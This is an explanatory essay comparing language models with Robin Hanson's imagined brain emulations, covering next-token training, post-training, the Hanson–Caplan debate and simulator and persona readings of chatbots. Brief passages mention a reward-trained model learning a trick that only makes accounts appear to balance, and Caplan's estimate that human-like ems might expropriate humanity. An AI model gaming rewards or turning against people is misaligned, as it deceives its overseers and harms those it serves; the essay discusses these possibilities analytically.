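# Are language models human-like? Imitation of human text compared with emulated human minds

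## Copying a brain and predicting text: two routes to a human-like machine

A large language model is a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers) trained to predict text, most of it written by people. Today's chatbots and software agents run on these models, and they joke, apologise and express frustration in recognisably human ways. Researchers disagree about how much human psychology underlies this behaviour.

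Before language models were very useful, some forecasters expected human-like machines to come from computer copies of particular human brains. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) imagined an economy staffed by these copies, which he calls ems, short for emulations. Nobody has built an em, but ems are still a useful comparison because it is fairly clear why one would be like a person, and much less clear why a language model would be.

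For example, a wholesaler that needs a bookkeeper could run an emulation of an accountant who has done this work for twenty years, or give its ledger to a language model.

### Copying a brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out the standard plan for an emulation. First, technicians scan a brain. With present methods, this means chemically preserving a dead brain, cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photographing each slice under an electron microscope. Next, software traces every nerve cell from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the contacts through which cells signal to each other) and assigns each cell a mathematical model of how it turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Finally, a computer runs all the cell models together, connected to a simulated body so that the copy can see and type.

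None of these steps requires anyone to understand how the brain produces thought. Interviewed by Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compares copying a brain to moving an old program onto a new computer. A programmer could study the old program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same thing. Or she could write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program without studying it.

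The accountant has read every invoice date twice since a bad mistake early in her career, which she still remembers. Both the habit and the memory depend on how her brain cells connect and respond, but the technicians don't need to know where to find either. If they copy the cells and connections accurately enough, the copy will have both, along with her dislike of being caught out. Hanson similarly says that ems get their desires from the "spaghetti code that evolution gave humans", including desires that no longer serve any purpose.

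Much depends on what counts as "accurately enough." Sandberg and Bostrom assume that at some level of detail, the finer workings stop mattering to the larger ones, much as a chip's logic doesn't depend on the exact currents inside it. They call this scale separation. If brains have no such level, whole brain emulation isn't feasible. When they polled experts at a 2007 workshop, most put the necessary level somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the chemistry inside each cell. That is a wide range, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists the question among the field's central unresolved problems.

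Brain mapping is still far from what copying a human brain would require. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the largest brain map so far, that of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain imaged so far at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or roughly 0.00007 percent of the whole.

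A map of a brain's connections doesn't contain everything needed to simulate the brain. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can one run a brain from the map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains how Philip Shiu and colleagues turned an earlier fly map into a working model. The map showed the wiring and the number of contacts between cells, but not the strength of the signal at each contact or how contacts change with learning. The researchers therefore estimated strength from the number of contacts and gave every neuron the same firing threshold. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing cells, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, as it should. Some of the model's other predictions held up in live flies and some failed.

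The emulated accountant is still a thought experiment. In March 2026 a startup, Eon Systems, announced that it had connected a fly-brain model to a virtual body and obtained several behaviours. The company had not released the new part of this work when The Decoder reported the claim in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A researcher who spent a year on human brain emulation writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that he expects a human brain to be running on a computer within the next few decades.

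### Predicting text

The other route starts from documents. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), defines a language model as a system that, given a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every possible next word, or strictly every next token, which may be a word or a piece of one. In the book's example, an illustrative model given the phrase "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

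Training needs a score for how bad each prediction was. Developers use the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss at position *t* = −log *p*(*w*ₜ₊₁ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ)

Here *w*₁ to *w*ₜ are the tokens so far. If the phrase continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53. A correct prediction made with full confidence has a loss of zero. The training program averages the loss over a batch of text, makes a small adjustment to each of the network's numbers in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats the process with more text. It does this over an enormous quantity of writing. One open collection, Dolma, holds three trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code, books, encyclopaedias and social media.

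Learning which words tend to follow which lowers such a network's loss only up to a point, because some text is hard to predict without working something out. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written at the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28. A network has to be able to multiply to predict the digits reliably. Similarly, it has to be able to add to reliably predict the total at the bottom of a column of figures in a ledger.

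Predicting a story places a similar demand on a model, but with people instead of numbers. Marks and colleagues show a passage completed by one of Anthropic's models, in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a senior job. She doesn't know that David has been after the same job for months. He gives her a lukewarm reference.

Suppose the text has reached the words "David wrote her a" and the next word is "lukewarm". A network that has learned only how people usually describe references might favour "glowing" and give "lukewarm" a probability of 0.02, for a loss of 3.9. A network that also takes into account what David wants might give it 0.3, for a loss of 1.2. (The probabilities are invented, and the losses are their negative natural logarithms.) Linda's beliefs also affect the prediction. If the next sentence describes how she greets David the following morning,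 she is more likely to thank him than accuse him, because she still thinks he is on her side. If an earlier sentence had said that she'd seen his application, the likely greeting would be different. Over millions of stories, arguments and forum quarrels, a network that tracks what each person believes and wants will have a lower loss than one that doesn't.

This shows that training favours tracking characters' minds, but not how a network does the tracking, because the loss depends only on the network's output probabilities. If two networks made the same predictions, they would get the same score, even if one worked close to the way a human reader follows a story and the other worked nothing like it.

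### From base model to assistant

Researchers call a network that has had only this training a base model. It continues text, so it may not do what someone asks. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their textbook, reproduce a failure from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. When a user asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, the model wrote, "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a reasonable continuation, because lists of similar requests are common on the web.

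A base model given the wholesaler's ledger might produce the missing entries, a forum post complaining about ledgers, or another exercise from the same accounting course. It learned from text by many authors and can continue in the style of any of them.

Post-training is further training that turns the model into something an employer could use. In one part of it, developers collect requests together with good responses and train the model on them with the same next-token loss as before. Another part uses rewards. People compare two answers to the same question, a second model learns to score answers the way those people would, and training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that score well. If the question is what malaria is, the model might produce a sourced definition or a flat statement that it doesn't know. People prefer the definition, so definitions become more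 likely. For some tasks a program can check the answer, and the reward can then depend on whether the answer is right. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* credits this last kind of training with improving models on verifiable questions and helping them towards longer, more independent work.

These methods differ in how closely they tie a model to human writing. Training on examples is still imitation, but rewarding correct answers is not. If developers reward a bookkeeping model whenever the accounts balance, it may learn a method that no bookkeeper ever wrote down, or a trick that makes the accounts appear to balance. Post-training usually produces a recognisable character that answers users, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant and distinguish from the network that produces it.

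### What each route copies

An emulation copies the process that produces one person's behaviour. Developers train a language model to predict text written by millions of people, then adjust it using rewards.

Sandberg and Bostrom have a formal way of putting the difference. Describe a brain by its state *x* at each moment, a rule *f* that takes the present state and the inputs *I* to the next state, and a rule *g* that turns the state into outward behaviour *O*:

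*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A second system simulates the first if, starting from a matching state and given the same inputs, it produces the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if its inner rule is also *f*, allowing for a relabelling of the states. (No copy of a brain would match the original moment by moment for long, since brains are noisy and small differences grow, so in practice the two ask only that an emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done.)

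Zanichelli and colleagues apply the distinction to a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The researchers say a diary holds far too little information to specify the writer's brain.

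That seems right for one person and one diary, but it applies less to a model trained on the writing of millions, at least when the question is what people have in common. Other people's writing can't reveal the accountant's first bad mistake. But thousands of people have written about being ashamed of an error at work, what they did next and what they told the boss, and together those accounts contain a good deal of information about shame. The information is uneven, since people write down only some of what they do, and Jurafsky and Martin note that a disproportionate share of training text comes from authors in the United States and other developed countries.

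### Alike in what respect?

On 31 December the wholesaler's manager asks for an invoice dated 3 January to be recorded in the old year's books, which would improve that year's sales figures. The emulated accountant and the language model both politely refuse and offer to record it in January, in nearly the same words.

This is likeness of behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom counted the ability to perform every task of a normal human job among the highest criteria for a successful emulation. A language model with that ability would meet the criterion without being a copy of anyone.

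Two systems are alike in mechanism if similar inner processes produce their behaviour. A faithful emulation of the accountant is like her in this way by design, because signals pass through copies of her brain cells in the same pattern as they would in her brain. The language model has a different architecture and a very different history. It may still have arrived at steps that resemble hers, because some problems have only a few good solutions, but its polite refusal is poor evidence of that. Researchers would have to look inside the network to find out.

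The two are alike in motive if they act for similar ends. The accountant refuses because she cares about honest books and would be ashamed to sign false ones. Something in the language model may also work as an aim of keeping the books honest. Its aim may instead be closer to producing whatever earned reward in post-training, as refusals of this kind did. Or it may have no aim, and produce a refusal because that is what a careful bookkeeper in a text would be likely to write next. A model could also share the accountant's end but pursue it through quite different machinery, so an answer about mechanism doesn't settle the question of motive.

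The differences have no practical consequence that afternoon, but they start to matter when circumstances change. If the manager adds that the firm closes on Friday and that nobody will ever open the ledger again, people who know the accountant can make a decent guess at what her emulation will do. The same guess is useful for the language model only if knowledge about people carries over to it.

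In this report, a finding or theory about people transfers to language models if it predicts what models do in situations that nobody used to fit it. For example, if psychologists had shown that bookkeepers let more errors pass for clients they like, a faithful emulation of a bookkeeper should show the same bias as the person it copies. A language model might show it too, but its training text may well include the psychologists' paper, so a match on the original experiment could be recall. Adjusting the theory until it fits the model's past answers wouldn't show transfer either. A better test would be to write down a prediction and then put the model in a setting unlike the published one, such as approving refunds for a friendly supplier.

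People who study language models disagree about what to expect from such tests, partly because they disagree about what a language model is. On the simulator reading, a base model can produce many characters and has no single character of its own, so the honest bookkeeper is one of many it could have produced. On the persona reading, post-training selects and refines one human-like character, whose traits explain most of what the system does, including the refusal. On the alien-mind reading, the network behind the character thinks, and may come to want things, in ways unlike any human, so the bookkeeper's behavior reveals little about the network. On the cultural-technology reading, a language model is a way to access human culture, like print or a library, and not a mind, so the refusal reproduces the recorded practice of many accountants.

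## The Age of Em and its human-like emulated workers

Findings about people should transfer to an em if they transfer to any machine, and Hanson built a long forecast on that assumption. *The Age of Em*, which he expanded in 2018, covers the wages, cities, friendships and politics of an em society. He reached most of its conclusions by working out what standard results about people imply for people whom anyone with a spare computer can copy.

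### From copied brains to social science

Hanson writes that an em, made by scanning a person's brain, has that person's "mental habits and styles." In a later essay, *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), he adds that ems could be tired, hopeful, proud or ashamed, and that their psychology might differ from the average person's but would usually stay near the range of human variation.

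Although ems are software, Hanson thinks their owners mostly couldn't edit out boredom or the wish for a holiday, because people would have learned to copy brains without learning how they work. He allows for perhaps a thousand useful tweaks but no reorganisation of the mind. Tweaks would be more likely to weaken an inclination, such as the ones for art, sex or parenting, than to remove a major capacity. Traits that support social life, or that humans share with most other mammals, would last longest.

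This lets him use social science. He assumes that ems are cheap, markets are competitive and governments regulate lightly, then asks what standard theory predicts for one area of life after another.

Employers would also choose whom to copy. If one accountant is better than all the others, a firm can run five hundred copies of her instead of hiring the next 499. Hanson therefore expects most ems to descend from fewer than a thousand people, about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. This means he needs findings about exceptionally productive people rather than average ones.

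Copying also lowers pay. Suppose the hardware for one accountant costs a dollar an hour and firms pay twenty (the figures are invented). Whoever makes another copy of her gains nineteen dollars an hour, so people keep copying her until pay falls close to a dollar. Hanson expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em once ems of a thousand different people compete for jobs. Pay would fall this way whatever the accountant was like, but what she does when she is that poor depends a great deal on what she is like.

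### Four predictions and the traits behind them

Hanson predicts that poor ems will spend most of their time working, perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day (a day as the em experiences it, however fast its computer runs). The prediction assumes that ems tire and want their evenings off, as humans do, since a program that never tired would have no reason to stop at twelve hours. People in rich countries now work far less than this, but humans have worked such hours before. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week. Six twelve-hour days come to 72 hours.

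Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. He expects ems to trust their clans more than people trust their families or identical twins, so clans would raise money, accept legal liability and negotiate over work as units. Copying makes the members alike, and the human tendency to favour kin and people like oneself makes them trust each other. The same tendency would make a copy of the wholesaler's accountant a poor choice to audit her books. Hanson thinks favouritism within clans would be worse than family nepotism is today, and that ems would need strong policies against it.

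Hanson gives two reasons for predicting that ems would be religious. The first is that more productive people today tend, he reports, to be married and religious, so an employer who selects for productivity would also select for religion, intentionally or not. The second is that he associates poor farming societies with honour, order, hierarchy and faith, and expects poor ems to move back towards those values, perhaps with more group singing. This reason depends on people bonding through shared ritual. (Existing religions would have to work out what they teach about the death and sins of copies.) The first reason, which depends on diligence and faith going together in the same person, seems to me a shaky basis for prediction, because a correlation among ordinary workers may not hold among the thousand most productive people alive.

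Romantic attachment is the clearest example of a trait that ems would have only because they inherit it from humans. Ems reproduce by copying, so sex has no reproductive use for them, and an engineer designing a worker from scratch would have no reason to include romantic attachment. Employers might try to suppress it, as earlier rulers did with eunuchs. But Hanson expects the demand for sex and lasting partners to persist, because the scanned brain has it and the available tweaks can't cleanly remove it. In his analysis, if employers want more workers of one sex than the other, the sex in less demand runs slowly to save money and speeds up to meet its partners.

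### What he expected of other AI

This scenario requires ems to arrive before other kinds of AI take the jobs. Hanson assumed that when ems arrived, AI not based on brains would be "less than halfway" to human-level abilities.

Hanson explains his estimate in *Human Legacies*. He had been an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, and when he met other experienced researchers he asked how far their subfield had come in twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10 percent of the way to human level, with no noticeable acceleration. At those rates, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. He expected the technologies for ems to be ready within roughly a century. Ordinary AI research would cover 25 to 50 percent of the distance in a century.

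Researchers' direct forecasts were much shorter, at thirty or forty years, but Hanson trusted them less because experts know more about their own subfield's past than about the whole field's future. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he adds that people give different dates when the question is rephrased, for example to ask when most people will lose their jobs.

That is a reasonable argument against the forecasts, but his own estimate extrapolated from an informal poll in a straight line over centuries. It also treated AI as a collection of subfields that each had to progress separately. Language models have advanced translation, question answering and programming together within a few years, using one general method.

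Hanson's strongest statement about how unlike people he expected these other machines to be comes from an interview with Klein (2016), *Q&A With Robin Hanson*: "traditional machines and software are very different from humans". He was explaining who would keep a job. Where machines and people differ greatly, each can be better at many tasks, but ems are such close substitutes for people that an em that is better than a person at some jobs is probably better at nearly all of them. In *Human Legacies* he goes further and suggests that a society of ordinary robots might be organised like our largest software systems.

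Hanson's weakest statement, in the same essay, is that a robot-dominated world could grow gradually out of a human one, and that "machines might fit into the social slots which humans had previously occupied." He also expected that if ems came first, developers of ordinary AI would borrow parts modelled on em brains, because those parts would fit more easily into an economy of ems.

Hanson didn't rule out human-like machines other than ems. He guessed that future software would resemble past software, but only in the absence of good reasons to expect a particular change. Training a network on most of what people have written looks like such a reason.

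### Caplan's objection

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, also thought Hanson had exaggerated the difference between ems and other AI. But he thought so because he expected ems to be like robots.

Caplan makes ten criticisms in his review on the economics site Econlib, two of which concern human-likeness. The first is that Hanson claims to avoid the philosophy of mind but assumes throughout that ems are as human as anyone else. As evidence, Caplan says the book contains almost nothing about biological humans, whom he regards as our actual descendants. Hanson answered in Overcoming Bias that he was applying the human sciences to ems and could hardly write "machines that act like humans" every time he meant a worker. He added that very little happens to biological humans in the period. Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that this explanation is bizarre,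 since on Hanson's own account these humans become fabulously rich almost overnight.

Caplan is right about the emphasis, but I don't think his point damages the forecast. Hanson's prediction that ems will work long hours and favour their clans depends on them behaving like people, whether or not they are conscious. Caplan doubts that they would be conscious, and that matters for whether a hard life is bad for an em.

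The second criticism is more serious. Caplan asks why employers who copy only a tiny sample of humanity wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. In that case, most of Hanson's details would be close to the opposite of the truth, and in a later summary on Econlib Caplan calls talk of ems' love lives and religiosity "silly". He argues that docile workers are more profitable. In an Econlib post of July 2016, he writes that the owner of a docile slave doesn't have to spend anything on torturing and frightening him, which is why slaveholders sent rebellious slaves to "breakers".

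Hanson granted that ems might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today. But he replied on Overcoming Bias that workers have varied a great deal in both, and that we still use what we know about living people to understand dead ones. In a second post there, *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he added that the most productive people he knew weren't remotely robot-like. He had used dozens of articles on what makes workers productive, and none found that robot-like workers or tortured slaves were the best at modern jobs.

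He also argued that mass slavery would bring owners little profit. An owner's profit from a slave is roughly a free worker's wage minus the slave's upkeep, so little profit is left if competition has already driven that wage down to the cost of hardware.

Caplan replied on Econlib that the literature Hanson cited covers workers who are free to quit. He gave Stalin's nuclear scientists as a counterexample, since they could not quit and fear made them build a bomb quickly. He argued that threats should work even better on ems, because employers would have accurate information about the output of copies of the same few people and wouldn't waste punishments on workers who were already doing their best. Hanson responded in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect good treatment for their ems or be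 killed against their will.

Neither Caplan nor Hanson had evidence about workers whom an employer can pick from billions of people, copy and delete. Caplan offered one striking case, and Hanson had a large literature, but it was about people in different circumstances. I find it plausible that employers would select for willingness, but much less plausible that the workers they selected would have no recognisable personality, at least in jobs that call for initiative or persuasion.

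Caplan and Hanson tried to measure how much depended on their dispute over whether ems would be robot-like. Caplan had said that at least 90 percent of the book's details would be wrong if ems were robot-like slaves. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, and after doing so in Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan lowered the figure to 80 percent. For example, he thought robot-like ems in huge cities might produce free-trade zones but not the merged nations Hanson expected. Hanson set aside four of Caplan's 23 quotations as misreadings, quibbles or cases that Caplan couldn't judge. Caplan disagreed with 12 of the remaining 19, or 63 percent. Six of those disagreements came from his view that ems would be robot-like, and without them he would have disagreed with about 31 percent. The sample is small and Hanson was judging his own book, but the result suggests that much of the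 forecast would hold even if ems had a different personality.

Caplan's argument applies more strongly to language models. An em's owner can choose only among people who exist and then make limited tweaks, while a developer can reward whatever conduct the customer wants. If customers want a bookkeeper who never complains and has no private life, the developer can aim for that directly in post-training, even if no such person has ever lived.

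### Hanson on language models

Around early 2023, when chatbots were already in wide use, Hanson told Hanania in the interview *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that nearly all useful computer systems were specialised tools, not general agents with goals about their whole future. He said anyone worried about AI with goals could use AI without them. Developers have since turned language models into agents that carry out long assignments, so his description now fits less well. Hanania summarises Hanson as expecting future machines to have something in common with us for a while and then become very different.

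On the podcast Cognitive Revolution, Hanson and the host compared ems with language models, and human brains with old software systems. The episode's outline lists a discussion of reaching "full human level AI in the next 60-90 years". If that was Hanson's own estimate, it is much shorter than his earlier one of two to four centuries. It would also weaken the case for an em era, which requires ems to arrive before other human-level AI, because other AI might then be ready at the same time as ems or sooner.

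In 2016, Hanson explained the slow loss of human jobs by saying that computing power grows exponentially while automation grows steadily. He seems to still hold this view, since the outline describes the same pattern. If the amounts of computing that different jobs need are spread over many orders of magnitude, a tenfold increase in computing power makes only another modest batch of jobs automatable. On this view, a language model that passes a demanding test may still displace few workers.

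Hanson has also criticised how people regard AIs. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* quotes him as arguing that talk of AIs becoming very different from us sets off a general fear of difference, and that "hate" and "intolerance" are not too strong for this attitude. In a September 2026 post on Overcoming Bias, "Don't Other AIs", he begins by asking Grok 4.6, a language model, to summarise how humans usually "other" outsiders. These remarks don't commit Hanson to the view that a language model has a person's psychology, since someone can object to the fear of foreigners and still think that foreigners are quite different from his neighbours.

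Another post, "AI is Acceleration" on Overcoming Bias, says almost nothing about whether AI is human-like. Hanson argues that most of the troubles people attribute to AI are troubles with the future, which AI may only bring sooner. Wages have risen for centuries because wealth grew faster than population, and he expects them to return to subsistence once someone finds a faster way to grow the population. That is also one of the main conclusions of his em forecast, though he reaches it here without mentioning brains. A reply to a reader, apparently by Hanson, says that the post made no claim about when AI will reach human level or when ems will be feasible. He does not withdraw the em forecast in any of these comments.

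### Cheap copies and human-like minds

The fall in wages is the clearest example of a prediction that depends only on cheap copying, since any machine that does a worker's job, costs little to run and is easy to duplicate would cause it. Hanson's prediction about training also depends only on cheap copying. In *Human Legacies*, he expects firms to train one em for a job and then copy it many times, so that the labour market resembles today's product markets, with a few main suppliers. A developer that trains one language model and runs it for thousands of customers already does much the same.

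His estimate that the economy would double every month or so doesn't depend on human-likeness either, since the same reasoning applies to any kind of robot. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson notes that some 3D printers can make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could reproduce itself in a week. If it took ten times as long, the printer would need about five weeks. If factories could also make workers, they wouldn't have to wait for the human population to grow. Caplan's objection, which also applies to any kind of robot, is that zoning, scarce materials and hundreds of other bottlenecks would slow everything down. He would be amazed if the growth rate even doubled.

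Other predictions of Hanson's depend on both copying and psychology. He expects most em work to be done by "spurs", copies that begin at the start of a workday and end or retire when it is over, because they cut costs by a factor of two or three. Any software that can be copied could be used this way, but a spur has the original em's memories and knows what will happen when the workday ends. Hanson therefore has to assume that it will see this as choosing to forget an afternoon rather than as dying. An employer could also put an em into a simulation that it can't distinguish from real work. Hanson thinks ems would suspect a test whenever their situation looked unusual and would be especially loyal and reliable as a result, which assumes that they mind being caught.

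Ageing is harder to classify. Hanson expects an em's mind to become too inflexible to compete after a subjective century or two. But he thinks this happens to complex adaptive systems in general, including large programs, so it might affect other software too.

The safety of ordinary humans depends heavily on what ems are like, and Hanson and Caplan disagree about whether human-like ems would be safer. Hanson compares humans in the em era to today's retirees, whom we rarely kill or rob. He hopes that ems who share our laws and financial systems, and have social ties to us, will leave us alone for similar reasons. Caplan argues on Econlib that robot-like ems would leave humans in charge, but that human-like ems would develop their own identity and eventually turn on humans, who would be a rich minority that no longer contributed anything.

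Caplan also gives a number. If each generation of ems has a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance that it happens within *n* generations is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

He puts the risk at around 40 percent per human year, which assumes about a hundred generations in that year. At Hanson's typical speed of a thousand times human, ems would live through a thousand subjective years in that time, so each generation would last only ten. Generations of twenty-five years would reduce the number to forty and the risk to about 18 percent. That is still alarming, though the underlying risk of 0.5 percent per generation is only an illustration. Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen after the age of em, which he expected to last a year or two.

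## Base models as simulators of the people in their data

A base model has to write like an honest accountant to predict a wholesaler's ledger, and like a thief to predict a novel whose bookkeeper steals the money. On the simulator reading, a base model is mostly this ability to write like different people.

### Where the idea came from

The computer scientist Jacob Andreas gives the most easily tested version of this view in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). He claims that a language model, while predicting text, sometimes forms a rough and partial representation of what the writer believes, wants and intends. He also claims that this representation shapes the text the model produces next, much as a person's beliefs and intentions shape their writing. He adds that neither claim makes language models human-like in any general sense.

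Andreas demonstrates both claims with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, even where the sets contradict each other. He generated 10,000 articles, each with one author, and trained a small neural network on them without labels showing who had written what.

Most articles in the encyclopedia are internally consistent, even though the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself. Most of the articles the network generated were also consistent: 31 percent fitted an A author, 33 percent a B author, and 36 percent only an author who believed everything. Five tokens into an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal activity with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average internal state for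 A articles, it produced A statements 89 percent of the time.

He also cites evidence from ordinary text. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted good and bad ratings with 92 percent accuracy. The researchers could make the network write favourable or hostile reviews by fixing that unit at its highest or lowest value.

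The word "simulator" comes from *Simulators*, a September 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. The essay distinguishes the trained network, which is a rule for continuing text, from the characters in the text, which janus calls simulacra. The laws of physics govern every movement of a student's pen during a French exam, but if the student fails, that doesn't mean the laws are bad at French. Similarly, the characters are the ones who know French or want revenge, and the network will just as readily continue a story in which they fail. janus also suggested that written traces of human behaviour might be enough to build convincing virtual people without copying a brain.

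Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, built on this essay. They suggest treating a chatbot as playing a role, so that people can discuss its apparent beliefs and lies without attributing a human mind to the network. They compare it to an improviser, who works out who the character is as the scene goes on, rather than to an actor who has studied one part in advance. More exactly, the system maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new line narrows the range. They call this "role-play all the way down" because they don't think any of these characters is the network's real self.

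These writers differ in how much they claim about the inside of the network. Andreas says that the network represents the beliefs and aims of a text's writer, which researchers can check by examining and altering its activity. janus mostly discusses the goal of training, and so what a nearly perfect predictor would be like. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network represents characters. If researchers had looked for these representations and found none, Andreas would have been wrong, but it would still make sense to describe a chatbot's behaviour as role-play.

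### The mixture of writers

Suppose that only two people could have written an email, an accountant and a novelist, and that they are equally likely. The email contains the phrase "carried forward". The accountant would use this phrase at that point with probability 0.08, and the novelist with probability 0.01. (These numbers are invented, as are the others in this example.) By Bayes' rule, the probability that the accountant is the writer is now

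(0.5 × 0.08) / (0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.89

A second phrase that favours her as strongly would raise it to about 0.98.

The best prediction of the next word is an average of the two writers' probabilities, using these weights. Suppose the next word is "ledger" with probability 0.05 if the accountant is writing and 0.002 if the novelist is. Before "carried forward" appeared, the best prediction was 0.026, halfway between the two. Afterwards it is 0.89 × 0.05 + 0.11 × 0.002, or about 0.045.

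With any number of possible writers *z*, the probability of the next word *w* is

*p*(*w* | text) = Σ *p*(*w* | text, *z*) × *p*(*z* | text)

where the sum runs over all the writers. Each writer's weight, *p*(*z* | text), is proportional to how likely that writer was at the start multiplied by how well they explain the text so far.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright et al., 2026) uses the same formula with an integral instead of a sum. Its *z* includes a speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals, so the accountant has one value of *z* on an ordinary Tuesday and another on the night before a tax deadline.

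They also explain why training should push a base model towards this formula. The average loss on human text has two parts:

average loss = *H*(human text) + KL(human text ‖ model)

The first part, *H*, is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can reduce. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies with which people continue such text, and is zero only when the two match. Training can lower only the second part, so with unlimited data and perfect training the model would match the human frequencies.

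The words a model generates also affect which kind of writer it imitates as it continues. In an example from Andreas, a model has produced the words "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and then happens to pick "sentient". Very few writers believe this, but the model now has to predict what else such a writer would believe. Nothing about the model favoured that writer before it picked this unlikely word.

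Researchers have shown only for simplified tasks that models follow Bayes' rule in this way. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) reviews a 2022 result by Xie and colleagues that an ideal predictor trained on text from a mixture of simple artificial sources can use its prompt to infer which source it is continuing. The result depends on certain assumptions, such as that the sources are different enough to tell apart. In other experiments, small networks came close to the exact Bayesian answer. Neither result covers arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

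### Twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues use a game of twenty questions to show that a model needn't commit to any one character. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then asks whether it is alive, whether it would fit in a shoebox and so on. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object, such as a teapot. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot can name a different object, such as a lantern, that also fits every earlier answer.

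This wouldn't happen if the chatbot had chosen a teapot at the start. It only had to keep each answer consistent with the earlier ones, so a set of objects remained possible until the last reply picked one. Shanahan and colleagues think the same is true of the character the chatbot is playing.

An emulation would be one person throughout. Suppose the emulated accountant thinks of a teapot, and her operators save her state just before she reveals her choice. Every time they restart her from that point, she will say "teapot" unless she decides to lie, because her copied brain stores the choice. (If they restart her from before she chose, she might choose something else.) In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, her state *x*(*t*) carries the choice from one question to the next. A plain chatbot carries forward only the text of the conversation, which doesn't record a choice.

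*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) turned this into an experiment. A program played hangman with a chat model that was supposed to have picked a secret word. Partway through, the researchers split the conversation into branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word that fitted the letters so far. A consistent host would confirm the word it had revealed and reject the rest. In a second version, the model played a patient with a hidden illness, as it might for a medical student practising diagnosis. Standard chat models failed regardless of size.

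Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that this is unavoidable. Suppose "card" and "cart" both fit the conversation so far, and the player guesses T. If the model's only input is the conversation, its probability of giving each reply is the same whichever word is secret, but the correct reply depends on the word. The proof doesn't rule out a model that always picks the same word after the same opening. Such a model could stay consistent by picking the word again each turn, but it would be easy to beat.

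The tests used chat models, but the argument applies equally to a base model. It doesn't apply to a model that can keep private notes. When the researchers added a private memory that lasted from turn to turn, consistency returned. Shanahan and colleagues had mentioned a similar remedy in a footnote. The lack of commitment therefore depends on the chat interface as well as the network. A model with private notes could presumably keep to one character as it does to one word.

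Regenerating replies can also help explain why a chatbot gave a false answer. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. It will keep naming France as champions however often the user regenerates the answer, because that is what a well-informed person would have said in 2018. A model that is making things up will give a different answer each time. A model playing a dishonest car dealer may also give the same answer each time, but it will tell different lies to a buyer who knows the car's age and a buyer who knows its mileage.

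### Tests against human writing

Kang and colleagues tested whether base models reproduce the range of things people say. They used seven base models and the post-trained version of each. They removed human-written turns from five collections of conversations, including Reddit threads, chats with AI systems and travel planning, and had each model write eight replacements.

They then measured how closely the models' turns overlapped with the human ones, on a scale where a score near 1 means the two sets are statistically indistinguishable. Base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on three of the collections. The post-trained versions scored much lower. The researchers attribute this to post-training, which they say narrows the mixture of voices towards a single one.

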